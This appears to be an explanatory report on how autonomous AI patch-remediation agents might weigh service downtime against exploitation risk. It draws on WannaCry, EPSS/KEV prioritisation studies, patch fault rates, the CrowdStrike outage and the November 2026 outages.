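# How autonomous defensive agents should trade service availability against known vulnerabilities

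## What a remediation agent has to decide

Software on running systems contains flaws that attackers can use to break in, and the usual fix, installing a corrected version, often interrupts service. A remediation agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out fixes for known flaws on live machines. Its basic decision is whether to interrupt the service now or wait for a better time and risk an attack in the meantime. Human administrators have made this decision for decades, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 is a well-documented case of it going badly.

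WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reached the National Health Service (NHS) in England on 12 May 2017. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, on 14 March, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts in March and April asking hospitals to install it. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Staff went back to pen and paper, five trusts diverted emergency ambulances, and NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled 19,494 appointments. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected hospitals with uninfected ones. It found about 6% fewer admissions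 a day at the infected hospitals and valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. It found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, though it calls mortality a crude measure of harm.

Smart (2018) wrote in the official review, *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied the patch. HSJ, a trade magazine for health managers, asked the trusts themselves and got more varied answers. Most of the worst-hit trusts that admitted to gaps had started installing the patch but not finished. Barts Health, which reported the most cancellations, said it had applied the patch in full and blamed old machines running Windows XP, for which Microsoft released no patch until after the attack. Both accounts may be right, since a trust can install every available patch and still own machines that have none. Some trusts had held the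 patch back because they feared it would crash their ageing clinical systems.

That fear was reasonable. In 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread outages (Nurse, 2025, *To Patch or Not to Patch*). After a string of American outages in November 2026, former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws fast can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

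So a hospital can lose the use of its computers through patching, through leaving them unpatched, or through its own reaction to an attack. Of the 80 trusts, 46 reported disruption without infection. Some of these had switched off email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice had not reached them in time.

With downtime on both sides, it is tempting to count everything in minutes of lost service and have the agent minimise the total. That would beat counting one side only, but it leaves a good deal out. An intruder can copy data, or corrupt it, while the service runs perfectly well. NHS Digital believed that WannaCry led to no theft of patient data. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, was less lucky: its failure to patch a known flaw affected 147 million consumers and ended in a $700 million settlement, a case that Nurse takes from an American regulator's warning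 to other firms. Recovery costs money too. The UK health department put WannaCry's lost output at about £19 million and the later IT work of recovering data and restoring systems at about £73 million, figures that Ghafur and colleagues quote beside their own. (Their estimate is lower partly because they counted only observed changes in hospital activity, where the department assumed disruption to 1% of all NHS services.)

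The harm from downtime also depends on when it happens and whether it was planned. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) argue in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that organisations can largely control the disruption from patching but largely cannot control the disruption from an attack. An hour's outage that hospital wards have planned for at three on a Sunday morning is less disruptive than one that begins without warning on a Friday afternoon.

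### Terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the system's owner did not intend. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each published vulnerability its own number, and people also call a single entry "a CVE". On 13 November 2026 the year's count of entries passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, although the number of flaws that need urgent patching has not grown much.

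A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. For example, the National Audit Office found that properly managing internet-facing firewalls would have protected NHS trusts from WannaCry, whether or not they had patched. In their NIST publication, Souppaya and Scarfone use the term more broadly, counting patching as one way to "mitigate" a risk. This report uses the narrower sense because an agent that can use a blocking rule to reduce the risk for a week faces a different decision from one that can only patch or wait.

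Availability is the share of time, or of requests, in which a service works for its users. A service that is down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month has an availability of about 99.9%. The exposure window is the time a system runs with a known vulnerability open. For an unpatched Windows 7 machine in an English hospital, it had lasted at least 59 days when WannaCry arrived. The window can also start before any patch exists, since researchers sometimes announce a flaw days or months before the vendor has a fix. Until then, the agent can only use mitigations.

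### Why patching interrupts a service

Replacing a program's file on disk does not change the copy already running in memory, so many patches take effect only when someone restarts the program or, if the flaw is in the operating system, the whole machine. Some products support live patching, which changes the running copy without a restart.

A patch may also slightly change how a component behaves and break another program that relied on the old behaviour. Such a defect, whether in the patch or its installation, is called a patch fault if it breaks or degrades the service. Repairing it may mean uninstalling the patch, going back to the previous version or restoring the machine from a backup. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that a patch can also accidentally change security settings, opening a new vulnerability while closing the old one.

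Operators with spare machines can reduce the interruption through failover. They move the work to a standby machine, patch and restart the original, then move the work back. Users may still lose whatever they had in progress during the switch, and if the standby fails while the original is restarting, there may be no other machine to take over.

The restart is one step in a longer cycle. Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2020), in *Software Security Patch Management*, reviewed 72 studies and divide the work into five phases:

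1. Staff learn of a new patch and obtain it from the vendor.
2. They scan their systems for the vulnerability, assess the risk and decide which patches come first.
3. They test the patch, sort out its dependencies and make backups.
4. They install it on the target machines.
5. They verify the installation, watch for unexpected interruptions and deal with any that appear.

Verification has no natural end, because someone who restores a machine from an old backup can bring the vulnerability back with it.

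Much of the disagreement within organisations is about how long to test a patch. More testing lowers the chance of deploying a faulty patch, but it leaves the vulnerability exposed for longer. It also takes staff time and can still miss the fault. Research has helped less than one might expect. Of the tools and practices that Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed, 38.9% address scanning, assessment and prioritisation, and only 20.8% had been rigorously evaluated in industry.

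### From recommending to acting

A vulnerability scanner finds flaws and gives a person a list, often ranked. A remediation agent also changes the machine. Product names do not reliably show the difference. Microsoft's "Vulnerability Remediation Agent" scans continuously, ranks what it finds by risk and recommends fixes for an administrator to review and approve, so it is still a recommender by the definition used here. Harness, a software company, launched agents in August 2026 that go further. One drafts and validates a fix before submitting it to developers for approval, according to SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026). Other vendors now offer AI that puts fixes into production without approval, according to *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?*, Techstrong Learning's announcement of a vendor-sponsored webinar on the risks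 of doing so.

Writing a patch and installing one are separate skills, and an agent may have only one of them. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes a test of two mid-2026 models on six difficult CVEs. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and made no erroneous change to the application's behaviour, and both models had a low success rate. Newer models have since replaced them, so the result may already be dated. Still, it is a reason to think that a patch an agent has just written is more likely to contain a hidden fault than one a vendor has tested and released. The agent decides when and where to install either kind in much the same way.

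A remediation agent at an English hospital in April 2017 would have had to decide which flaw to deal with first, and on which machines. The alerts about the WannaCry patch were among 39 that NHS Digital issued between March and May. HSJ found that Southport and Ormskirk, one of the worst-hit trusts, had patched all the PCs it could but not its servers. The trust cancelled 3,089 appointments and operations.

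The agent also has to decide whether to act tonight, in the next maintenance window (a period that the operator sets aside for interruptions), or after another week of tests. It has to choose what to do as well. Some MRI scanners with Windows XP built in could not be patched, so the hospital's best protection was to disconnect them from the network, which could leave staff moving results by hand. Finally, the agent has to decide whether to ask a person before acting. Asking leaves the flaw open for longer, but it gives someone who knows the wards a chance to check the plan.

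These choices depend on one another. Adding a firewall rule tonight may make it reasonable to test a patch for a week, and a standby server may allow patching before Sunday. An agent that chooses the flaw, the machine and the time separately will miss such combinations.

### Policies and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. People work from policies too. Souppaya and Scarfone hold that no organisation can assess the risk of every new vulnerability afresh, and advise managers to define a few scenarios in advance, such as routine patching, emergency patching and machines that cannot be patched, with a maintenance plan for each. A programmer could write those plans into an agent as fixed rules.

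Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error instead. The program acts in an environment, typically a simulated network to begin with, and receives a number, the reward, as it goes. The training procedure adjusts the program so that actions which lead to a higher total reward become more likely. The reward function is the formula that produces the number. An engineer might write:

reward = −(minutes of lost service) − 5,000 × (number of intrusions)

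A program that has learned this formula well will give up as much as 50 minutes of service to lower the chance of one intrusion by a percentage point, because 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. It will do so whether or not the engineer chose 5,000 with that trade-off in mind, and it will give an intrusion that defaces a web page the same weight as one that empties a patient database. An agent built on a language model may work from written instructions instead of such a formula. Its choices still trade service against security, but at a rate nobody has written down.

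### The question

It is more sensible for an agent to minimise the total service it expects to lose, whether to attacks or to its own patching, than to minimise only the exposure window or only the downtime it causes. An agent concerned only with exposure will restart a hospital's records system at noon on a Monday, and one concerned only with its own downtime will never install a patch that needs a restart. To minimise the total, the agent has to estimate how likely an attack is while the flaw stays open and how much downtime the patch will cause, both of which are hard to estimate. Even with both estimates, the total doesn't account for stolen data or for who bears the loss. WannaCry led hospitals to cancel urgent appointments for at least 139 people with suspected cancer, who had no say in when anyone patched the affected systems.

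A remediation agent needs an objective, which raises the questions of what it should minimise and who should decide. The parties who could decide disagree. Souppaya and Scarfone describe a standing divide between the managers who run a service, who see patching as lost productivity, and those who secure it. Vendors make part of the decision by setting defaults. Microsoft's agent recommends expediting an update immediately when the flaw scores 9.0 or more out of ten on CVSS, a common severity scale, so an administrator who accepts every recommendation also accepts that threshold. Regulators and customers also have a stake in the decision.

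## How likely an open vulnerability is to be exploited

Attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, knew of attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 CVEs disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). An agent that treated every vulnerability as equally urgent would fix about 73 for each one that attackers are known to have exploited, and many of those fixes would require a restart.

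To do better, the agent needs the exploitation hazard, λ, which is the chance per day that someone successfully attacks a given system through a given open vulnerability. Nobody publishes λ, so operators have to start from public signals about the vulnerability, none of which measures λ itself.

### What the public signals measure

The base severity score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something such as open a file, and how much a successful attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score does not depend on whether anyone has ever tried to exploit the flaw. High scores are also too common to narrow the list of vulnerabilities much. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) collected 28,377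 CVEs, of which 16,182 scored 7.0 or more.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that sensors somewhere will record exploitation of a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, publishes new scores daily. Mell and Spring (2025) explain in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* that the training data come from a few security-monitoring companies with sensors on their customers' networks. Failed attempts, such as an attack on a patched server, also count as exploitation.

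EPSS also does not use a flaw's own attack history as an input. When its developers tried adding it, the model relied on past attacks so heavily that it gave very low scores to flaws without any, which defeated the purpose of predicting new attacks. As a result of leaving this history out, EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers already use. The developers advise users to let direct evidence of exploitation override the score.

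The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides some of that evidence in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA lists a flaw once it has confirmed attacks, provided the flaw has a CVE number, a fix or workaround, and some relevance to the US government or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the catalogue held 1,228 of about 260,000 CVEs.

Absence from KEV is weak evidence of safety. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait. In the first half of 2026, these machines recorded attacks through 61 newly exploited CVEs, and CISA had listed only 12 of them in KEV (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Entries on such lists usually stay there permanently, so a listing doesn't show how often attackers use the flaw today.

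Mell and Spring proposed LEV (Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities), in a paper from NIST, to find flaws that the lists have missed. It estimates the chance that someone has already observed exploitation, using nothing but old EPSS scores. The calculation divides the time since a flaw's first score into 30-day windows, takes the EPSS score at the start of each, and multiplies together the chances that nothing happened:

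LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ)

If the last window is incomplete, its score shrinks in proportion. Mell and Spring cite a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin. The flaw's EPSS score never exceeded 0.16 in 20 windows, but the small chances combined to give a LEV of 0.70.

The formula has "≥" because EPSS scores run low once attacks have begun. It can also overestimate, because it treats the windows as independent. If EPSS overrates a flaw every month for the same reason, the error compounds. Nobody knows the margin of error, because no public dataset records when attackers first used each CVE. Even a cut-off as low as 0.1 catches less than 60% of the flaws in KEV. LEV is useful for choosing which flaws to investigate, but it estimates whether a flaw has already been exploited, and an agent deciding whether to wait until Sunday needs to know how likely exploitation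 is before then.

### How well the signals pick out exploited flaws

When an operator urgently fixes every flaw above some cut-off, coverage is the share of exploited flaws that fall above it, and efficiency is the share of flaws above it that attackers exploit. Fixing everything gives perfect coverage but very low efficiency. A remediation agent with poor coverage will leave open some flaws that attackers then use, while one with poor efficiency will restart services for many fixes that prevent no attacks.

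Shimizu and Hashimoto tested a decision tree that combines KEV, EPSS and CVSS on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security vendors' public reports described attacks on 90 of these. The tree first keeps flaws that are in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then marks those with a CVSS score of at least 7.0 as urgent.

| Rule | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS ≥ 7.0 | 0.5% | 90.0% |
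| EPSS ≥ 0.088 | 4.9% | 48.9% |
| In KEV | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| Full decision tree | 9.1% | 85.6% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that the tree was 18 times as efficient as CVSS, but KEV alone beat the tree on both measures. Adding EPSS to KEV caught only seven more of the 90 exploited flaws and brought in several hundred that no vendor had reported as exploited. (Their figure of 48 "additional" flaws combines these seven with 41 that KEV caught and EPSS missed.) The CVSS step then removed eight exploited flaws. Shimizu and Hashimoto think most of the eight could reasonably wait but concede that two, both open to attack over a network, perhaps should not.

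The test is weak evidence that an agent needs only KEV. KEV and the vendors' reports tend to record the same well-publicised attacks, so they were bound to agree. The test also used a copy of KEV from the end of the study period, when many of the attacks had already happened. An agent working in the middle of that period would have had a shorter list.

The EPSS developers' evaluation, which Shimizu and Hashimoto quote for comparison, used 6.4 million recorded exploits from commercial data. KEV's coverage was 5.9% in that evaluation, and EPSS reached 82.0% with the same cut-off of 0.088. Most of that reversal comes from what counts as "exploited". *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports exploitation activity for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month, roughly ten times the number in the KEV catalogue at the time. Sensors detect a lot of automated probing that never appears in vendors'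 reports.

Using KEV as the ground truth biases the test further, because KEV would score perfectly by definition and any model that takes KEV listings as an input has an advantage. If a model flags a flaw that attackers exploit only outside CISA's remit, the test counts it as a false alarm. Pinto, in *Evaluating Vulnerability Prioritization Strategies Based on CVSS and EPSS*, acknowledges that EPSS may draw on KEV data and tries to limit the problem by using only the first EPSS score each flaw received after publication. The study covers 31,779 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, of which 156 had entered KEV by April 2026.

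| Rule | Flaws to fix | KEV flaws caught | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS ≥ 7.0 | 13,532 | 130 | 1.0% | 83.3% |
| CVSS ≥ 9.0 | 2,714 | 64 | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| EPSS > 0.1% | 309 | 41 | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| EPSS > 0.5% | 44 | 28 | 63.6% | 17.9% |
| CVSS ≥ 7.0 and EPSS > 0.5% | 36 | 21 | 58.3% | 13.5% |
| CVSS ≥ 9.0 or EPSS > 0.5% | 2,739 | 84 | 3.1% | 53.8% |

An EPSS cut-off of 0.5% produced a very short list, nearly two thirds of which ended up in KEV, but it missed 128 of the 156 KEV flaws. Also requiring a high CVSS score reduced both the share of the list that ended up in KEV and the number of KEV flaws caught. Accepting flaws that met either the EPSS or the CVSS cut-off worked better, catching 20 more KEV flaws than CVSS 9.0 alone with only 25 more fixes.

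These results assume an agent that looks at each flaw once, on the day its first score appears, when little public information exists. An agent that reads the scores daily should do better, though not for every flaw, because CISA had already listed 40 of the 156 before EPSS scored them.

All these tests count each exploited flaw once, however much damage it allows, so some rankings multiply the EPSS score by a severity weight. For example, EPSS alone ranks a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation above one with a 4% chance. If their severity weights are 1 and 4, the weighted ranking puts the second flaw first, with a score of 0.16 against 0.10. For the same number of patches, a team using the weighted ranking usually patches fewer flaws that get exploited, but this matters little if the ones it does patch would do more damage.

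It is better for a remediation agent to keep the probability of exploitation separate from the CVSS severity score. A probability multiplied by a severity weight is no longer a probability, so the agent cannot calculate a hazard from it. CVSS is also a crude guide to damage, because the base score does not reflect what a particular machine does for its users. The agent should account for damage when it estimates the loss from an intrusion.

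### Turning a 30-day probability into a daily hazard

EPSS covers 30 days, and the agent may be choosing between tonight and Thursday. If the hazard is constant at λ per day, the chance that nothing happens in 30 days is e^(−30λ). EPSS gives the chance P that something does happen, so 1 − P = e^(−30λ), and therefore

λ = −ln(1 − P) / 30

For P = 1.5%, λ is about 0.0005 a day. The chance of exploitation during a one-week wait is then 1 − e^(−7 × 0.0005), or about 0.35%.

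When P is small, dividing it by 30 gives almost the same answer. Mell and Spring do this in LEV2, a variant of their formula that uses a score for every day. For high scores, the result is much too low. At P = 90%, division gives 0.03 a day, while the exact formula gives 0.077.

The exact formula also fails at P = 1, where it gives an infinite hazard. Mell and Spring suggest ranking flaws by the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV estimate, and a 1 for anything in KEV. That is a sensible way to sort a queue, but an agent that used the result as P would interrupt any service, at any hour, for any flaw in KEV. LEV values don't belong in the formula either, because they cover past months or years rather than the next 30 days.

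Assuming a constant hazard is also a simplification, because attacks often surge after a vulnerability is disclosed or a working exploit is released. An agent can allow for this by recalculating λ whenever the score changes, but the score may lag behind events by a day or more.

### From the whole internet to one machine

The formula's λ is the daily chance that a sensor somewhere records an attempt, not the hazard for a hospital's records server. To estimate that hazard, the agent also has to consider whether the vulnerable component is running, whether an attacker can reach it, whether attackers are interested in this kind of target, and whether an attempt would succeed.

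For a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, a rough estimate of the hazard is λ multiplied by the chance that attacks, once they begin, will promptly reach this machine and work. If the operator puts the chance of reaching it at 20% and the chance of success at 50%, the hazard falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005 a day, or a little under 2% a year. Both percentages are invented here, and in practice they are often not much better than guesses. No public database contains them, so the operator has to estimate them from an inventory of its software, a map of its network and its own logs.

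The same method can badly understate the hazard for a flaw under mass attack. An EPSS score near 1 means that at least one sensor will almost certainly record an exploitation attempt in the next month. It doesn't distinguish one attempt from a million, and a machine exposed to the internet might face several a day. For such a flaw, the agent would do better to estimate the hazard from how often similar machines are compromised. If attackers break into 2% of comparable unpatched servers in a week, λ is −ln(0.98)/7, or about 0.003 a day.

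Reachability also changes when an attacker gets inside the network. The firewalls that could have kept WannaCry out of hospitals would not have stopped it spreading inside them. An agent that treats an internal server as safe because the internet cannot reach it has to revise that estimate as soon as someone finds an intruder on a laptop on the same network.

Attackers target some kinds of software more than others. Garrity found that content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the CVEs newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, largely because of WordPress plugins. A hospital that runs no WordPress sites can disregard many of these CVEs. Attackers also frequently targeted devices at the edge of networks, such as routers and firewalls.

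Age is a poor reason to relax. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits attack vulnerabilities at least five years old.

### What AI has changed

Garrity counted 495 newly exploited CVEs in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published CVEs had fallen to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Flaws that AI had helped to find were no more likely to be exploited than the rest, with confirmed exploitation of 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. Garrity concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest".

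That may already be out of date. The November figures give nearly the same ratio, 1,363 out of 100,000, but on a much larger base. If VulnCheck counted exploited flaws the same way both times, about 870 became known between July and mid-November, more than double the monthly pace of the first half of the year. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 884 for all of 2025.

Attacks are also coming sooner, though the measures differ wildly.

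| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to VulnCheck's list | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to listing in CISA's KEV | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Mean time to exploit, relative to the patch | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |

The CISA figures come from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. VulnCheck's median is much longer, at least partly because it includes old CVEs that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. The negative number means that, on average, attacks began a week before a patch existed. It is an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier value.

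A few attacks that began long before the patch can pull the mean below zero even if most exploited flaws are not zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a fix is available). In Garrity's data for early 2026, 23.4% of newly exploited CVEs showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. The number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200.

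These times describe only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit. A shorter time to exploit shifts more of the danger into the first days, when the agent is still testing the patch and the EPSS score is based on the least information, but it doesn't by itself make the average flaw more dangerous.

Working exploits may increasingly appear soon after a vulnerability is disclosed. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had for the first time used an AI framework to turn security patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Riley also describes security researchers who used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in print-management software within a day of disclosure. An operator that tests every patch for two weeks because attackers used to need a month should reconsider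 that schedule.

VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for CVEs published in 2025 and attributed much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. Published exploit code is one input to EPSS, so nonworking code could raise scores.

CVSS scores may be missing. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, NIST's National Vulnerability Database, a standard source of the scores, has prioritised KEV entries and critical software since 15 April 2026 and left everything else unscheduled. Even among flaws from 2024, Pinto had to exclude 7,778 of 40,704 because the database had not finished analysing them. An agent should treat a missing score as unknown, because reading it as zero will put some serious flaws at the bottom of the queue.

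### Whether the scores stay calibrated

EPSS scores are calibrated if they match how often exploitation happens, so that about one in ten of the flaws scored at 10% show exploitation within 30 days. Scores can rank flaws very well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the order would be the same and a team working down the list would not notice. But an agent that converts scores into hazards would overestimate the risk of waiting by a factor of about two and interrupt services too often.

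Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, which produces the scores, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random guess scores about 0.025 on this measure and a perfect model 1.0. Empirical Security also reworked the calibration so that the probabilities are closer to observed rates, but its announcement doesn't give a figure for how close they are.

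Recalibration corrects only for the attacks that sensors have recorded so far. A model fitted when attackers took weeks to write an exploit will tend to score new flaws too low in their first days once attackers need only hours. A growing number of CVEs that nobody attacks will also make the remaining scores too high unless the developers keep adjusting them. The two errors could cancel out on average, so EPSS would look well calibrated even though its scores were too low in the first days, which matter most to a remediation agent. A useful check would therefore group the scores by the age of the flaw as well as by their size.

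An operator cannot check this estimate from its own experience. At a rate of 0.00005 a day, one machine would go about 55 years on average between successful attacks through a given flaw. Checking the EPSS part of the estimate requires pooled attack records, most of which belong to security companies. The local part, reachability and the chance of success, is even harder to check. It is quite possible for λ, the daily rate of successful attacks, to be wrong by a factor of ten. The agent should therefore use a range, say 0.00001 to 0.0005 a day for the records server, and check whether it would make the same decision at both ends.

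## How much service a patch can cost

Patching can disrupt service in three ways. A planned interruption takes a machine offline for a few minutes at a time the operator chooses. A patch fault can unexpectedly take it offline for hours. A correlated fault, which affects many machines at once, can take down the whole service, including standby machines.

For a single machine, the expected loss is

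expected lost minutes = D + p × R

where D is the length of the planned interruption, p is the chance of a patch fault and R is the time that staff need to repair one. Suppose that a restart takes five minutes, 2% of patches are faulty and a repair takes four hours. The expected loss is then 5 + 0.02 × 240 = 9.8 minutes, and nearly half of it comes from an event that usually doesn't happen.

The formula works less well for a service that runs on several machines. Suppose a service has two machines and stays up as long as either works, and the agent patches both on the same night. If the machines fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the defect crashes every machine with that configuration, the chance is 2%, fifty times as high. The expected number of lost machine-minutes is the same in both cases, so the agent should count minutes of lost service instead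 to capture the difference.

### How often patches are faulty

The best-known measurement, Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, dates back to 2017. It examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% of the fixes harmed the software in some way, and 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability.

An agent shouldn't simply use 5% as p. That figure could be too high, because many of the defects Li and Paxson counted in developers' code would never bring down a service, or too low, because it leaves out botched installations and conflicts with other programs on the operator's machines. The 7% matters because an incomplete patch means a second interruption for the operator later, and until then the agent's records wrongly show the flaw as closed.

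An operator can estimate p from its own history, unlike the exploitation hazard. If it installed 2,000 patches last year and had to reverse 12, p is about 0.6%, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 1%. That range is much narrower than the one for λ. The estimate applies only to patches like last year's, so an agent that also installs patches written by AI should count those separately.

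Patches are also getting bigger. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). If 50 of the fixes in an update affected a given machine, and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The real figure should be far lower, because vendors test the bundle as a whole. Still, an agent that reuses last year's p per update assumes that an update with eight times as many fixes is no riskier.

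### The CrowdStrike outage

The defective CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 was a set of new detection rules rather than a patch. The rules were for Falcon, a security program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Like a patch, the update was a defensive change, and CrowdStrike sent it to every customer at once, as a careless remediation agent would do with a patch.

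CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required a comparison with that value, so the program read past the end of its list. Because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike's tests had also used a wildcard in that field, and its automatic checker was written as if the program would supply all 21 values.

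CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that they had by then crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Many of these crashed again at every restart, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete a file by hand on each one. The share of sensors back online took until 29 July to reach about 99%. An agent that based R on the vendor's response time would have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the slowest machines.

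Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at about $500 million.

Some customers had set Falcon to run an older version as a precaution, but this did not protect them because the setting applied to the program and not to its detection rules. CrowdStrike has since added the missing check on the length of the list, expanded its tests, begun releasing new rules in stages and given customers control over when they receive them. An agent that relies on a delay setting needs to find out which kinds of update the setting covers.

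An operator can't estimate the chance of a correlated fault from its own records the way it can estimate p. If it has installed 500 updates without a correlated fault, it can only rule out rates above about 0.6% with any confidence (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). That is still a high rate for a fault that might stop a hospital for a week.

### The outages of November 2026

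Several large American services failed within about a week in November 2026. The stated causes are mixed, although many people blamed rushed security patches.

| Service | When | Cause given by the owner or government |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and Teams | 12–13 November | Defect in a July fix, a traffic surge and missing capacity |
| US air traffic control | 13 November | Bad installation of a new router |
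| JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | 16 November | Software bug |
| Internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Week of 16 November | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| Apple Pay, App Store and iCloud | Week of 16 November | Internal update |

*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) also lists a system outage after which United Airlines delayed and cancelled flights.

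Microsoft's preliminary report, summarised in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), is one of the more detailed published explanations of an outage. In July, Microsoft installed a fix with a hidden defect on its gateway servers. In November, traffic surged while nearly 14% of capacity was offline for an unrelated reason, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Load tests had missed the defect, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. A Microsoft executive said AI tooling had not caused the problem.

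The July fix had therefore run for about four months before it failed. Operators often hold a patch back for a week or two so that others can discover its faults. This delay helps with faults that appear at the first restart, but it would not have caught Microsoft's, which appeared only under heavy traffic on a reduced number of servers. The CrowdStrike mismatch had also sat unnoticed in the program for months until a new rule exposed it. An agent should keep watching a patched service even after several days without problems, and it should be able to connect a failure in November with a change in July.

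During the air traffic failure, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide that Friday afternoon after instability spread to 17 of its 22 en route control centres. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA says the stop did not directly cause all of them.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December, which NPR reported in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He came back on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line. The fault stopped the router from configuring itself, but he forced the change through, and signals flooded the network over a backup copper line.

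Bedford's "bad installation" remains a preliminary finding, and the companies give different accounts. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer for a software change, while the manufacturer says its device worked as the installer had configured it (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a wrong configuration and poor monitoring of the network. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including its testing before deployment (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). All these accounts describe the work as an equipment upgrade, and nobody has described it as a security patch.

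The evidence that rushed patches can disrupt service comes mainly from reports about banks and the NSA. The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private conversations, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc relays this report but had not verified it. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner separately told Fortune that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages.

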